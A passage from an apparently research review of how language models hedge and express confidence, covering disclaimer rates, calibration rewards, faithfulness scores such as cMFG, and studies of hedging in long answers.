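| Base model | 12% | 5.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, no template | 36% | 15% |
| Instruction-tuned, with template | 53% | 1% |

Training raised the disclaimer rate by 24 percentage points on plain-text input, and adding the template raised it by another 17. More than a third of the difference in disclaimer rate between a base model and an ordinary assistant therefore came from the prompt format. Maczan found that adding the template increased disclaimers and reduced claims of experience in all eight instruction-tuned models.

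He also looked for the difference inside three of the models. He took the average internal activity for responses with a disclaimer, subtracted the average for responses without one, and added the result to the model's activity as it wrote. Without the template, this raised the disclaimer rate to about the level the template produced, or above it. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the rate rose from 52 to 75 percent, the same as with the template.

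The evidence is weaker for Qwen 2.5 7B. Subtracting the disclaimer pattern lowered its disclaimer rate by only 10 points. Adding a random pattern of the same strength, which should have made little difference, lowered it by 25.

Disclaimers about a model's feelings or abilities are not hedges on its claims. On factual requests, such as explaining a combustion engine, all the models hardly referred to themselves. The study also groups all training after the base model together, so it can't show how much of the increase came from preference training.

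Comparing a base model given plain text with an assistant given a chat template changes both the training and the format. If Zhou and colleagues ran the LLaMA-2 assistants with their usual template, the format could explain some of the reversal from hedges to boosters. Running the assistants without the template would show how much.

### Training that rewards stated doubt

The simplest remedies would change the preference data. Zhou and colleagues propose adding more examples with epistemic markers, training annotators to notice their own bias against uncertainty, and automatically checking datasets for that bias. They also mention swapping the labels on some comparisons, but warn that this could introduce new biases. Simply rewarding more hedges would be a mistake, because a model could then put "I think" before every answer.

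The reward has to depend on whether the doubt was justified. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe a method for reasoning models called RLCR, short for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. It earns a point for a right answer, minus a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome:

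reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 30 percent chance of being right. If q is 1, the average penalty is 0.70 and the average reward is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If q is 0.3, the average penalty falls to 0.21 and the average reward rises to 0.09.

In general, the model maximizes its average reward by stating the true probability p that its answer is right, which earns p² on average. This rises with p, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right. It can't gain by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. A reward for correctness alone doesn't encourage accurate confidence, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer.

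Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improves both accuracy and calibration. They also found that weighting answers by their stated confidence when combining several attempts at a question improved results further.

RLCR rewards numerical confidence estimates, though, which doesn't necessarily change a model's default wording. Attaching a number to every claim would be awkward in conversation, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

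Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to express its confidence in words, but only from examples, without a reward for accuracy. To reward wording directly, developers would need an automatic measure of how sure each answer sounds, and the model would also learn that measure's mistakes. If the measure scored "I don't know" as fully decisive, for instance, training could penalise an honest abstention as overconfidence.

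## Whether hedges track a model's own confidence

A developer who wants to reward wording that conveys the right degree of confidence has to choose whether to compare it with the answer's accuracy or with the model's intrinsic confidence. Comparing it with accuracy tests whether the model can both judge how reliable its answer is and put that judgement into words. Faithful calibration, which uses intrinsic confidence, tests only whether the model can put its judgement into words.

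For a single claim, the faithfulness score is

F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is the decisiveness of the wording, usually scored by an LLM judge, and C is the model's intrinsic confidence. Both run from 0 to 1. A perfect match gives a score of 1, and an unnecessary hedge costs as much as an equally large overstatement. An answer with several claims gets the average of their scores, as in this invented example.

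| Claim | D | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Whole answer | | | 0.725 |

The first claim expresses far more confidence than the model has, while the second expresses slightly less. Scoring each claim separately keeps these errors from cancelling out. Comparing average decisiveness with average confidence would give the answer a better score, 0.825.

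### Estimating confidence by asking again

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* introduced this score in 2024. To estimate C, the researchers asked the model the same question 20 more times and had an LLM judge check whether each new answer contradicted the original claim. C is the share of new answers that did not contradict it.

Suppose a model claims that a bridge opened in 1961. Of the 20 new answers, 14 agree, four name another year and two mention only that the bridge is old. Four contradictions out of 20 give a C of 0.80. *MetaFaith* counts an answer that neither supports nor contradicts the claim as half a contradiction, so C would be 0.75. Both rules ignore hedges in the new answers, so "probably 1962" contradicts the claim as much as "1962" does.

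The judges seem to do this part well. On 100 examples, Yona and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between confidence scores based on the judge's decisions and scores based on their own decisions.

How the researchers obtain the extra answers matters more. *MetaFaith* describes using beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations instead of drawing them at random. Beam search tends to return close variants of one answer, which could make a model look more confident than it is.

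### Averaging over confidence levels

A simple average of F would favour models that are usually confident. If a model never hedges, D is always 1 and F equals C. Its average F might then be 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones, only because its average confidence differs.

Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average F within each bin, and then average the ten results. They call this the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG. For a model that always sounds certain, the bins average about 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, which gives

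(0.05 + 0.15 + … + 0.95) / 10 = 0.5

So 0.5 is the score for a model whose wording never changes from full certainty. Other fixed habits score higher. If a model gives every answer the same decisiveness d, and its confidence is spread evenly, its cMFG is

1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

| Wording of every answer | D | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "I think" | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
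| Evenly balanced | 0.5 | 0.75 |

None of these habits shows which answers the model is confident in. Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness. That is correct if the model chooses at random between the two ends of the scale, but the score is 0.67 if every level is equally likely. A model can therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.7 by hedging more often, without placing its hedges any better.

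### The first tests

Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and three versions of Gemini, all now several generations old. The questions came from PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works, and from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The table gives the cMFG of the two strongest models.

| Prompt | Gemini Ultra, PopQA | GPT-4 Turbo, PopQA | Gemini Ultra, Natural Questions | GPT-4 Turbo, Natural Questions |
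|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Be less specific if unsure | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Hedge if unsure | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Hedge if unsure, with four examples | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

When the prompt did not ask for hedging, all five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they expressed no uncertainty in their answers. Some hedging was warranted, since even the most confident model had an average confidence (C) of only about 0.8 on PopQA. The basic prompt asked for a full answer of at most one sentence, which may have discouraged hedging.

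Gemini Ultra's 0.70 is the best result, but it is only a little higher than the 0.66 from adding "I think" to every answer. Decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated even in the best cases, so the models still hedged some high-confidence answers and stated some low-confidence ones plainly. Adding four sample answers, two decisive and two hedged, brought Gemini Ultra back down to 0.53, although the same method gave GPT-4 Turbo its best score.

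The scores exclude answers in which the model declined to commit itself, which made up about 1 percent of answers under the basic prompt and 10 percent under the request to hedge. So an instruction that makes a model abstain when it is unsure could help users without improving the model's cMFG.

### Sixteen models and ten datasets

*MetaFaith* repeated the test on a much larger scale in 2025, with 16 models and 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and other subjects. The researchers gave the models each question alone and with four different requests to express uncertainty. The table gives the average cMFG for some of the models, using the best of the five prompts for each dataset.

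| Model | Question only | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| OLMo2-7B-Instruct | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Tulu3-70B | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| All 16 models | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Asking models for hedges raised the average score by about 0.12, and the wording of the request made little difference. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results will have made the gain look slightly larger. Even so, no model averaged more than 0.62, which is below the score for always writing "I think".

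Within a model family, larger models scored only slightly higher. Training had a clearer effect, but only when the prompt asked for hedges. Three versions of Tulu3-8B, taken from successive stages of training, scored 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55 with the best prompts, and 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38 with the bare question. Later training may have made the model better at following a request to hedge without changing what it did by default.

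For 14 of the 16 models, there was no statistically significant relation between how confident a model was on a dataset and how decisive it sounded. One of the two exceptions was a base model, Llama3.1-8B. Because this test compares averages for whole datasets, it could miss a model that hedges the answers it is less confident in within each dataset.

Scores far below 0.5 are hard to interpret. A model that always sounds certain should score about 0.5 if no bin is empty, so a much lower score suggests empty bins, heavy hedging of confident answers or a scoring fault. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini both scored 0.00 with the bare question on HaluEval, a dataset that asks whether a given response contains invented facts, which requires wording and confidence to be at opposite ends of the scale in nearly every answer. The judge may have mishandled the yes-or-no answers. Without HaluEval, Gemini's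 average with the best prompts would be about 0.67 instead of 0.61, and GPT-4o-Mini's about 0.57 instead of 0.52.

The study also combined requests to hedge with methods for making confidence match accuracy. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities with a single number, changed cMFG by between −0.04 and +0.09. Two other methods, SAR and FaR, lowered it from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. The researchers conclude that improving factual calibration can harm faithfulness. That may be true of FaR, which has the model list facts and reflect on them before answering. But SAR estimates uncertainty from token probabilities, so the drop may come from a change in C rather than in what the model wrote.

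### Prompts about self-awareness

Simple requests and twelve more elaborate strategies, such as worked examples and step-by-step instructions, brought limited gains. The researchers then tried prompts based on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write instructions that describe the assistant as highly aware of its own confidence and give examples of uncertain language. They used 20 versions so that the result wouldn't depend on any single phrasing.

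The table compares these prompts with a simple request to hedge, using PopQA. The middle column is for prompts that kept the advice on hedging but dropped the description of self-awareness. Figures in the last two columns are averages over the two prompt-writing models.

| Model | Simple request | Hedging advice only | Hedging advice and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
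| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

*MetaFaith* describes the self-awareness framing as crucial, but that framing added only about 0.04 to 0.07 to cMFG. Between half and three quarters of the gain came from the more detailed advice on hedging. The full prompts raised models' average cMFG across all the datasets by up to 0.24 over the simple request, and largely preserved accuracy. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers 83 percent of the time.

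The scores are a substantial improvement, but a model could also get the highest one, 0.75, by sounding half sure of every answer. A breakdown by confidence level would show whether the prompts made models hedge the answers they were less sure of or hedge more in general. Annotators' preference for hedged answers doesn't settle this, because they may like a cautious tone regardless of how sure the model is.

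### Markers with a private meaning

All these scores depend on how people, or judges that imitate them, interpret a phrase. A model could score poorly and still use its markers consistently. For example, it might write "perhaps" whenever it is 90 percent confident and "possibly" whenever it is 60 percent confident. Most readers would misunderstand it at first, but someone who studied its outputs could learn what each word meant, and a program could replace "perhaps" with "very likely".

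In 2025, Jiayu Liu and colleagues tested whether a model's epistemic markers indicate similar accuracy across different sets of questions. They prompted seven models to use these markers while answering questions from seven datasets, covering subjects such as medicine, law and arithmetic. They defined a marker's confidence as the observed accuracy of the answers containing it, calculated this on one set of questions, and used it to predict the accuracy of answers with the same marker on others.

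The predictions were off by an average of 8 percentage points when the new questions came from the same dataset, and by 18 points when they came from a different one. When the models gave a percentage instead, the error was 17 points. For six of the seven models, a marker was better calibrated than a percentage if its accuracy on similar questions was known. The exception was GPT-4o, with an error of 8.6 points for markers and 7.6 for percentages.

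The ranking of each model's markers by accuracy also changed between datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest, at 0.37.

Accuracy isn't a fair test of whether a model consistently uses a marker for the same level of confidence, though, because accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are. A model could write "probably" only when 70 percent of its repeated answers agree, and still be right 90 percent of the time on an easy dataset and 50 percent on a hard one. The results fit this explanation, since each marker's accuracy closely followed the model's overall accuracy on each dataset.

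### Markers compared with intrinsic confidence

In May 2026, Gabrielle Liu, the first author of the 2025 study of 16 models, and Arman Cohan repeated the test with intrinsic confidence in place of accuracy. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* covers 13 models and 11 datasets. It defines the marker internal confidence of a marker E as

MIC(E) = (1/S) × Σ C(s)

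where S is the number of sentences containing E, and the sum runs over those sentences. If a model writes "probably" in three sentences whose confidence is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the value of "probably" is 0.7. The researchers calculated a separate value for each dataset, treated the absence of a hedge as another marker, and left out markers that appeared fewer than ten times.

They tested how stable these values were by using each one to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same marker. The table gives the average error of these predictions and two other measures. Spread is the standard deviation of a model's marker values within a dataset, divided by their mean. A small spread means that the model's confidence is nearly the same whichever marker it uses. Rank agreement is the average rank correlation between datasets.

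| Model | Error within a dataset | Error across datasets | Spread | Rank agreement | Rank agreement, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

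For GPT-5, the error was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets. Someone who learned what its markers meant on one kind of question would misjudge its confidence on another by 26 percentage points on average. The error was larger across datasets for all 13 models, so measuring intrinsic confidence instead of accuracy still doesn't support the idea that each model uses markers with stable meanings of its own.

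Confidence also varies a good deal between sentences that use the same marker. On PopQA, GPT-5's confidence averaged 0.26 when it used "not completely sure", but it was 0.80 in one answer that used the phrase about the writers of the first episode of *Lost*. In another case, the marker was only the frequency word "often", in "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae".

Gemini-3.1-Pro had the lowest errors, partly because its markers had such similar values. With a mean of 0.90, for example, a spread of 0.08 would mean a standard deviation of only 0.07. A dictionary that gave every marker the value 0.90 would then be nearly as accurate as one with a separate value for each, and it would hardly matter which dataset the values came from. The model could therefore get a low error even if its choice between "probably" and "possibly" were unrelated to its confidence. But its confidence in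 individual sentences would also have to vary little, so the similar markers can't explain the whole result.

### Plain statements and the ranking of hedges

Liu and Cohan conclude that the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences accounts for much of the apparent consistency in how models order their epistemic markers. When they left out sentences without a hedge, rank agreement fell for 11 of the 13 models. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

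A single marker can greatly change the rank correlation between datasets. Suppose a model uses three hedges, and their order on one dataset is unrelated to their order on another. The rank correlation will average 0. If plain statements are added to the list and always rank first, the average rises to 0.6, even though the order of the hedges is still unrelated across the two datasets.

The values printed for Qwen3-32B are less erratic than one would expect from the 0.27. The paper lists six common hedges, and four of them appear below for five of the 11 datasets.

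| Marker | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

"Might" and "possibly" had the two lowest values of the six markers on ten of the 11 datasets. The model is therefore less sure when it uses them than when it writes "probably". The low agreement in rankings may come mainly from markers that the paper doesn't list.

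The bigger problem is that the confidence behind each hedge varies by dataset. Models are much more confident when they say "possibly" on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, than when they say "probably" on SimpleQA. The judge in this study gave sentences with "probably" an average decisiveness of 0.68. By that standard, Qwen3-32B's "probably" overstates its confidence by 10 points on SimpleQA and understates it by 28 points on SciQ. A user can't correct for this without knowing how difficult that kind of question is for the model.

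### What the prompt asked for

The models produced these markers under a system prompt that told them to convey their uncertainty "by precisely hedging your answer", with at most one marker per sentence, and to provide only the hedged answer. A model could easily take this as an instruction to hedge everything. One of Qwen3-32B's answers begins "It is likely that the gas used in carbonated beverages is carbon dioxide", though all its repeated answers agreed on that claim.

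Hedges like this would raise the average confidence associated with a marker and reduce the differences between markers. A model that chose for itself when to hedge might use fewer markers, but each could be a better sign of doubt. The study doesn't test that. It also turned off the models' reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so the results may not apply to answers that follow a long reasoning trace.

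A separate experiment supports the suspicion that a model can have a higher cMFG and still use markers poorly. Liu and Cohan gave four models a prompt, like those in *MetaFaith*, that described them as highly aware of their own uncertainty. For all four, the values of different markers moved closer together. The spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama3.1-8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. This kind of prompt may bring the overall tone closer to the average confidence while making the choice of marker less informative.

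### Training the model to hedge

Other work changes the model so that it needs no special prompt. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express Their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses fine-tuning, while Ji and colleagues adjust a model's internal activity as it writes. Liu and Cohan note that both studies measure success by how decisive the wording would sound to people. This is the right standard for ordinary users, who have no way to learn how a particular model's use of hedges differs from their own.

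Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on sentences worded to match its intrinsic confidence. This made the model's wording a better guide to which answers were right, but that is only indirect evidence that its hedges had become more faithful to its confidence.

### Rewriting the answer afterwards

Yeh and colleagues leave the model unchanged and have a second model edit its answers. Their method, published in May 2026, draws its hedges from their dictionary of phrases and Beta distributions.

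In the most effective version, the first step is to ask the question 20 times and group the answers by meaning. If 14 answers fall into the largest group, the confidence estimate is a Beta distribution with α = 14 and β = 6, which has a mean of 0.70. The next step corrects the mean, using questions whose right answers are known:

μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b)

Here μ is the original mean and μ′ the corrected one. The logit function turns a probability into log-odds, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The method learns w and b from the data. If the model tends to be overconfident, w might be 1 and b might be −0.85, which would lower the mean from 0.70 to 0.50. The new distribution would then have α = 10 and β = 10.

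The program finds the five hedges whose distributions are closest to this one, and the editing model uses them to reword the answer. A plain statement might be reworded to include a phrase that suggests about even odds.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on answers from five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-20b. They report that it reduced calibration error and a measure they call Faithfulness Divergence, which is higher when learning whether an answer was right would greatly change readers' estimate, especially if they had agreed on that estimate.

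| Dataset | Reduction in calibration error | Reduction in Faithfulness Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 22% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 59% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 45% | 66% |

These gains are large but can't be compared with a rise in cMFG, because "faithfulness" here means agreement with whether the answer was correct. The correction step deliberately moves the wording away from the model's own confidence when that confidence is misleading. Without this step, the method would be closer to faithful calibration in the usual sense.

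The dictionary of hedges seems to help. When the researchers gave the editing model the target distribution without suggested hedges, the edited answers followed the target less closely and had higher calibration error. However, the comparison favours the dictionary, because the same three language models scored its phrases and later scored the edited answers. Human readers might see a smaller improvement.

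The best version needs 20 answers to every question in addition to the edit. Taking confidence from the wording of a single answer avoids the need for 20, but on MMLU it reduced Faithfulness Divergence by only 11 percent on average, and the results varied widely between models.

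## Whether hedges in long answers mark the uncertain claims

When an answer makes a single claim, a hedge clearly applies to that claim. A longer answer mixes facts the model knows well with guesses. Suppose an assistant's biography of a novelist makes ten claims, gets her birth year and the year of her first prize wrong, and ends with "some details may be inaccurate". The warning is true, but a reader who wants to find the errors still has to check all ten claims.

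### Precision and recall of hedges

To measure the placement of hedges, researchers split an answer into single claims, usually with a language model, and check each claim against a source such as Wikipedia. They then work out which claims each marker applies to, and calculate two figures:

precision = wrong claims with a hedge / all claims with a hedge

recall = wrong claims with a hedge / all wrong claims

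Suppose a second version of the biography drops the closing warning and hedges the birth year, the prize year and the novelist's first publisher, although it names the publisher correctly.

| Wording | Hedged claims | Wrong claims among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing warning, applied to every claim | 10 | 2 | 20% | 100% |
| Closing warning, applied to no claim | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |
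| Three named claims | 3 | 2 | 67% | 100% |

The closing warning has a precision of at most 20 percent, which is also the biography's error rate. A reader would do just as well by choosing at random which claims to check. Any precision figure has to be compared with the answer's error rate, because randomly placed hedges in an answer that is 60 percent wrong would have a precision of about 60 percent.

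Hedging correct claims and leaving errors unhedged can both mislead people. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging all the incorrect turns of a dialogue and no others cut people's acceptance of those turns from 59 to 34 percent and hardly affected their acceptance of the correct ones. When the system placed hedges by its own uncertainty, with a precision of 69 percent, acceptance of the correct turns it hedged by mistake fell from 87 to 49 percent. Acceptance of the errors it left unhedged rose slightly, from 56 to 62 percent.

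Many hedges in long answers contain no claim to check. "I'm not sure when she was born" gives no date, so the model is abstaining on one detail. Researchers therefore ask the model the matching short question, "When was she born?", and treat the hedge as justified if the model gets it wrong. Questions like this can also help measure the model's intrinsic confidence in a claim. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) notes that most existing methods for estimating uncertainty can't be applied directly to single claims in a long answer. One of its solutions is to generate five questions about each claim and average the uncertainty of the answers.

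### Ten models asked to hedge

Few studies have measured how current assistants hedge individual claims in long answers by default. Sadi and colleagues measured unprompted hedging in 2026, but only in short answers, where hedges had a precision of 64 percent and a recall of about 25 percent.

The most direct test on long answers is *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which prompted models from 2024 or earlier to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. Its roughly 4,000 questions are about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each question lists the facts the answer must cover, such as a film's director, release date and running time. This stops a model from avoiding the hard facts or hedging only trivial ones.

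The researchers also asked the model a short question about each fact five times, and counted the fact as unknown if all five answers were wrong. Precision here is the share of hedged facts that the model didn't know, and recall is the share of unknown facts that it hedged. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's other scores.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Facts the model didn't know |
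|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.8% | 6.0% | 15% |
| Llama-3-70B | 40.0% | 0.8% | 23% |
| Qwen2-72B | 44.3% | 2.8% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 1.1% | 38% |

GPT-4 had the highest recall of the ten models, but it hedged only 6 percent of the facts it didn't know. Its precision was no better than if it had placed its hedges at random. Calculated per 1,000 facts, GPT-4 hedged about 66, including only nine of the 153 it didn't know. Llama-3-70B hedged about five, including two of the 232 it didn't know. Its hedges were better placed than GPT-4's, but there were too few to help a reader.

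The paper contradicts itself on whether open or closed models hedged more accurately. In its results, the open models scored higher, with a precision of 37 to 58 percent, compared with 8 to 32 percent for the closed ones. But the open models generally got fewer of the facts right, which makes high precision easier to reach.

The test is also harsh on reasonable doubt. If a model has a one in five chance of answering a question correctly, it has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one right answer in five tries:

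1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The fact would then count as known, and a hedge on it would count as a mistake, even though the model is usually wrong about it. This rule may account for some of the low precision. It can't explain the low recall, because the model failed every time on the facts counted as unknown.

Recall was also low, at 0.5 to 5.4 percent, when the same models answered a separate short question about each fact with the same request to hedge, so length is not the main cause of the low recall.

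### Training on hedged biographies

A year earlier, in *LoGU*, much the same team (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had developed a way to train models to hedge specific claims. They started with answers from Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, had GPT-4o split the answers into claims and check them against retrieved passages, then prepared two versions of each answer. The good version turned wrong claims into hedges, so that a false birth date became "I am not sure when she was born". The bad version hedged the correct claims and left the wrong ones as they were.

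The model first learned to imitate the good versions. It then learned, through direct preference optimization (DPO), to prefer the good version to the original answer and the original to the bad version. DPO is a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. The table shows the results for biographies.

| Model | Version | Unhedged claims that were right | Precision of hedges | Wrong claims per biography |
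|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No request to hedge | 38.8% | not measured | 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Asked to hedge | 43.6% | 76.6% | 22.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Trained | 65.4% | 80.7% | 6.5 |
| Llama3-8B | No request to hedge | 51.9% | not measured | 20.4 |
| Llama3-8B | Asked to hedge | 53.8% | 65.4% | 14.9 |
| Llama3-8B | Trained | 71.4% | 70.9% | 4.8 |

Errors fell sharply, but most of them were not replaced with hedges. Mistral's biographies each lost about 21 wrong claims and ended with only six hedges. They also lost about five correct claims, and their average length fell from 401 to 256 tokens.

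The training data encouraged these omissions. To keep the text readable, Yang and colleagues limited hedges to about a fifth of the claims in a good version and left out any remaining wrong claims. For an average Mistral biography, with about 18 right claims and 28 wrong ones, this rule produces four hedges and deletes 23 or 24 wrong claims. Raters found answers from a model trained with this limit more helpful than answers from one trained with a 60 percent limit, but a reader can't tell that anything is missing.

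The paper doesn't report recall, but we can estimate it roughly. If 81 percent of the trained Mistral's hedges replace facts it would have got wrong, each biography has about five such hedges, alongside 6.5 errors without a hedge. Recall would then be about 44 percent, not counting errors the model left out.

Precision was lower on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, where the trained Mistral reached 55 percent. But only 14 percent of the original claims there were wrong, compared with 61 percent in the biographies, so the hedges on LongFact were much more informative relative to the error rate.

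*UNCLE* later tested the same kind of training on its own questions. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on long answers.

| Version | Precision | Recall | Known facts stated correctly | Unhedged facts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to hedge | 41.2% | 1.1% | 81.6% | 58.0% |
| Asked to hedge, with ten examples | 64.0% | 12.5% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Trained on short answers | 48.4% | 13.4% | 73.7% | 56.7% |
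| Trained on long answers | 59.6% | 40.7% | 57.6% | 51.5% |
| Trained on both | 56.1% | 34.2% | 65.7% | 58.5% |

Training on long answers raised recall from 1 to 41 percent. For every 100 facts, the model hedged about 15 more that it didn't know, but it correctly stated about 15 fewer that it did know. Its unhedged statements also became less reliable. Training on both kinds of answer gave a better balance, although the share of all facts that the model handled properly rose only from 50.7 to 53.6 percent.

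Training on long answers carried over to short questions, where recall reached 71 percent, but training on short answers carried over poorly to long answers, where recall was 13 percent. Developers who train a model to express doubt about single facts therefore can't assume that it will do the same in a biography.

### A probability for each claim

A hedge such as "I'm not sure when she was born" leaves out the model's best guess. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to give its best guess and its confidence in that guess. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model summarise them. If 90 percent of the paragraphs named the same band, for example, the summary would give that name with about 90 percent confidence. Llama 2 7B then learned to write such summaries in a single response.

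They then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reader, a model that reads the paragraph and assigns probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the right answer. Like the squared penalty in RLCR, this reward penalizes overstated confidence on average.

Band and colleagues trained the model on trivia questions, then tested it on writing biographies of 500 people. Claude 2 split the biographies into claims, removed the subjective ones and gave each remaining claim a confidence value. It copied stated percentages and used a published list of probabilities to convert phrases. Claim by claim, the model was more accurate and better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy alone. This is good evidence that the method can spread confidence statements through a long answer, even on a task the model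 wasn't trained on. Part of the gain in accuracy came from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

Precision and recall don't apply directly to these answers, because somebody first has to choose the confidence value below which a claim counts as hedged. A claim at 75 percent is hedged if the cut-off is 80 percent but not if it is 70 percent.

Other methods keep confidence out of the prose. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to add a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. They report that this is better calibrated than existing methods and 20 times faster than methods that compare repeated answers. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model reason about individual claims and give each its own confidence, so that it can drop the doubtful ones from its answer. This may reduce errors, but as with the omissions in the *LoGU* biographies,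 the reader can't tell what the model left out.

### One hedge over several claims

Splitting an answer into claims requires matching each marker to a claim, but it isn't always clear which claim a marker covers. Band and colleagues include a biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula One car designer, in which the trained model expresses 75 percent confidence that he was a chief designer for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren". If the figure applies to each team separately, the chance that he worked for both could be as low as 50 percent. If it applies to both together, the chance that he worked for each is at least 75 percent. The same biography gives 90 percent confidence that Byrne won several design awards, "including the prestigious Loeb Award". That figure covers both the general claim and the specific one, although a model's confidence in the two could easily differ.

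Scoring whole sentences avoids dividing them into claims, but loses information. In *LoVeC*, if a sentence contains one right claim and one wrong one, and the fact-checker gives it half marks, the ideal score is 5 out of 10. A sentence whose only claim has an even chance of being right should get the same score, even though only the mixed sentence contains a claim the reader could safely keep.

The position of a hedge can also affect how much of a sentence it covers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* compares hedges worked into a claim with phrases added after it. In "She studied in Leeds and won the prize in 1994, but I'm not sure", the hedge could apply to the prize, its date or the whole sentence. "She studied in Leeds and won the prize, possibly in 1994" limits the doubt to the date.

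### Errors that depend on earlier ones

Claims in a biography also depend on one another. Suppose an assistant confuses the novelist with a journalist of the same name, then makes five wrong claims drawn from the journalist's career. A hedge on the sentence that identifies her would warn the reader about the mistake behind all five. But a claim-by-claim count would show only one of six errors hedged, a recall of 17 percent. Repeating the hedge on the other five claims would raise recall to 100 percent without telling the reader much more.

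Short questions that test a model's knowledge also miss such errors. A model may correctly answer "What was her first job?" when asked only that question, but give the wrong job in a biography after confusing her with somebody else a few sentences earlier.

Treating claims separately can also produce contradictions. In one of the *LoGU* training examples, the preferred answer states that Leibniz developed calculus independently of Newton, then expresses doubt about whether he invented "the Leibniz calculus". Another example calls Suthida of Thailand Queen Consort and later describes her "specific royal title" as unknown. Both hedges count as improvements in the training data, although the surrounding text already contains the answers.

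### Vague caveats and false claims of mystery

Untrained models often hedge too broadly even when prompted to mark specific doubts. In the *LoGU* biographies, prompted models tended to write sentences such as "I have no detailed information about Annabel's early life." The trained models more often named the missing fact, as in "I am not sure when Annabel was born." Dates made up 26 percent of the trained Mistral's hedges and 39 percent of the trained Llama's.

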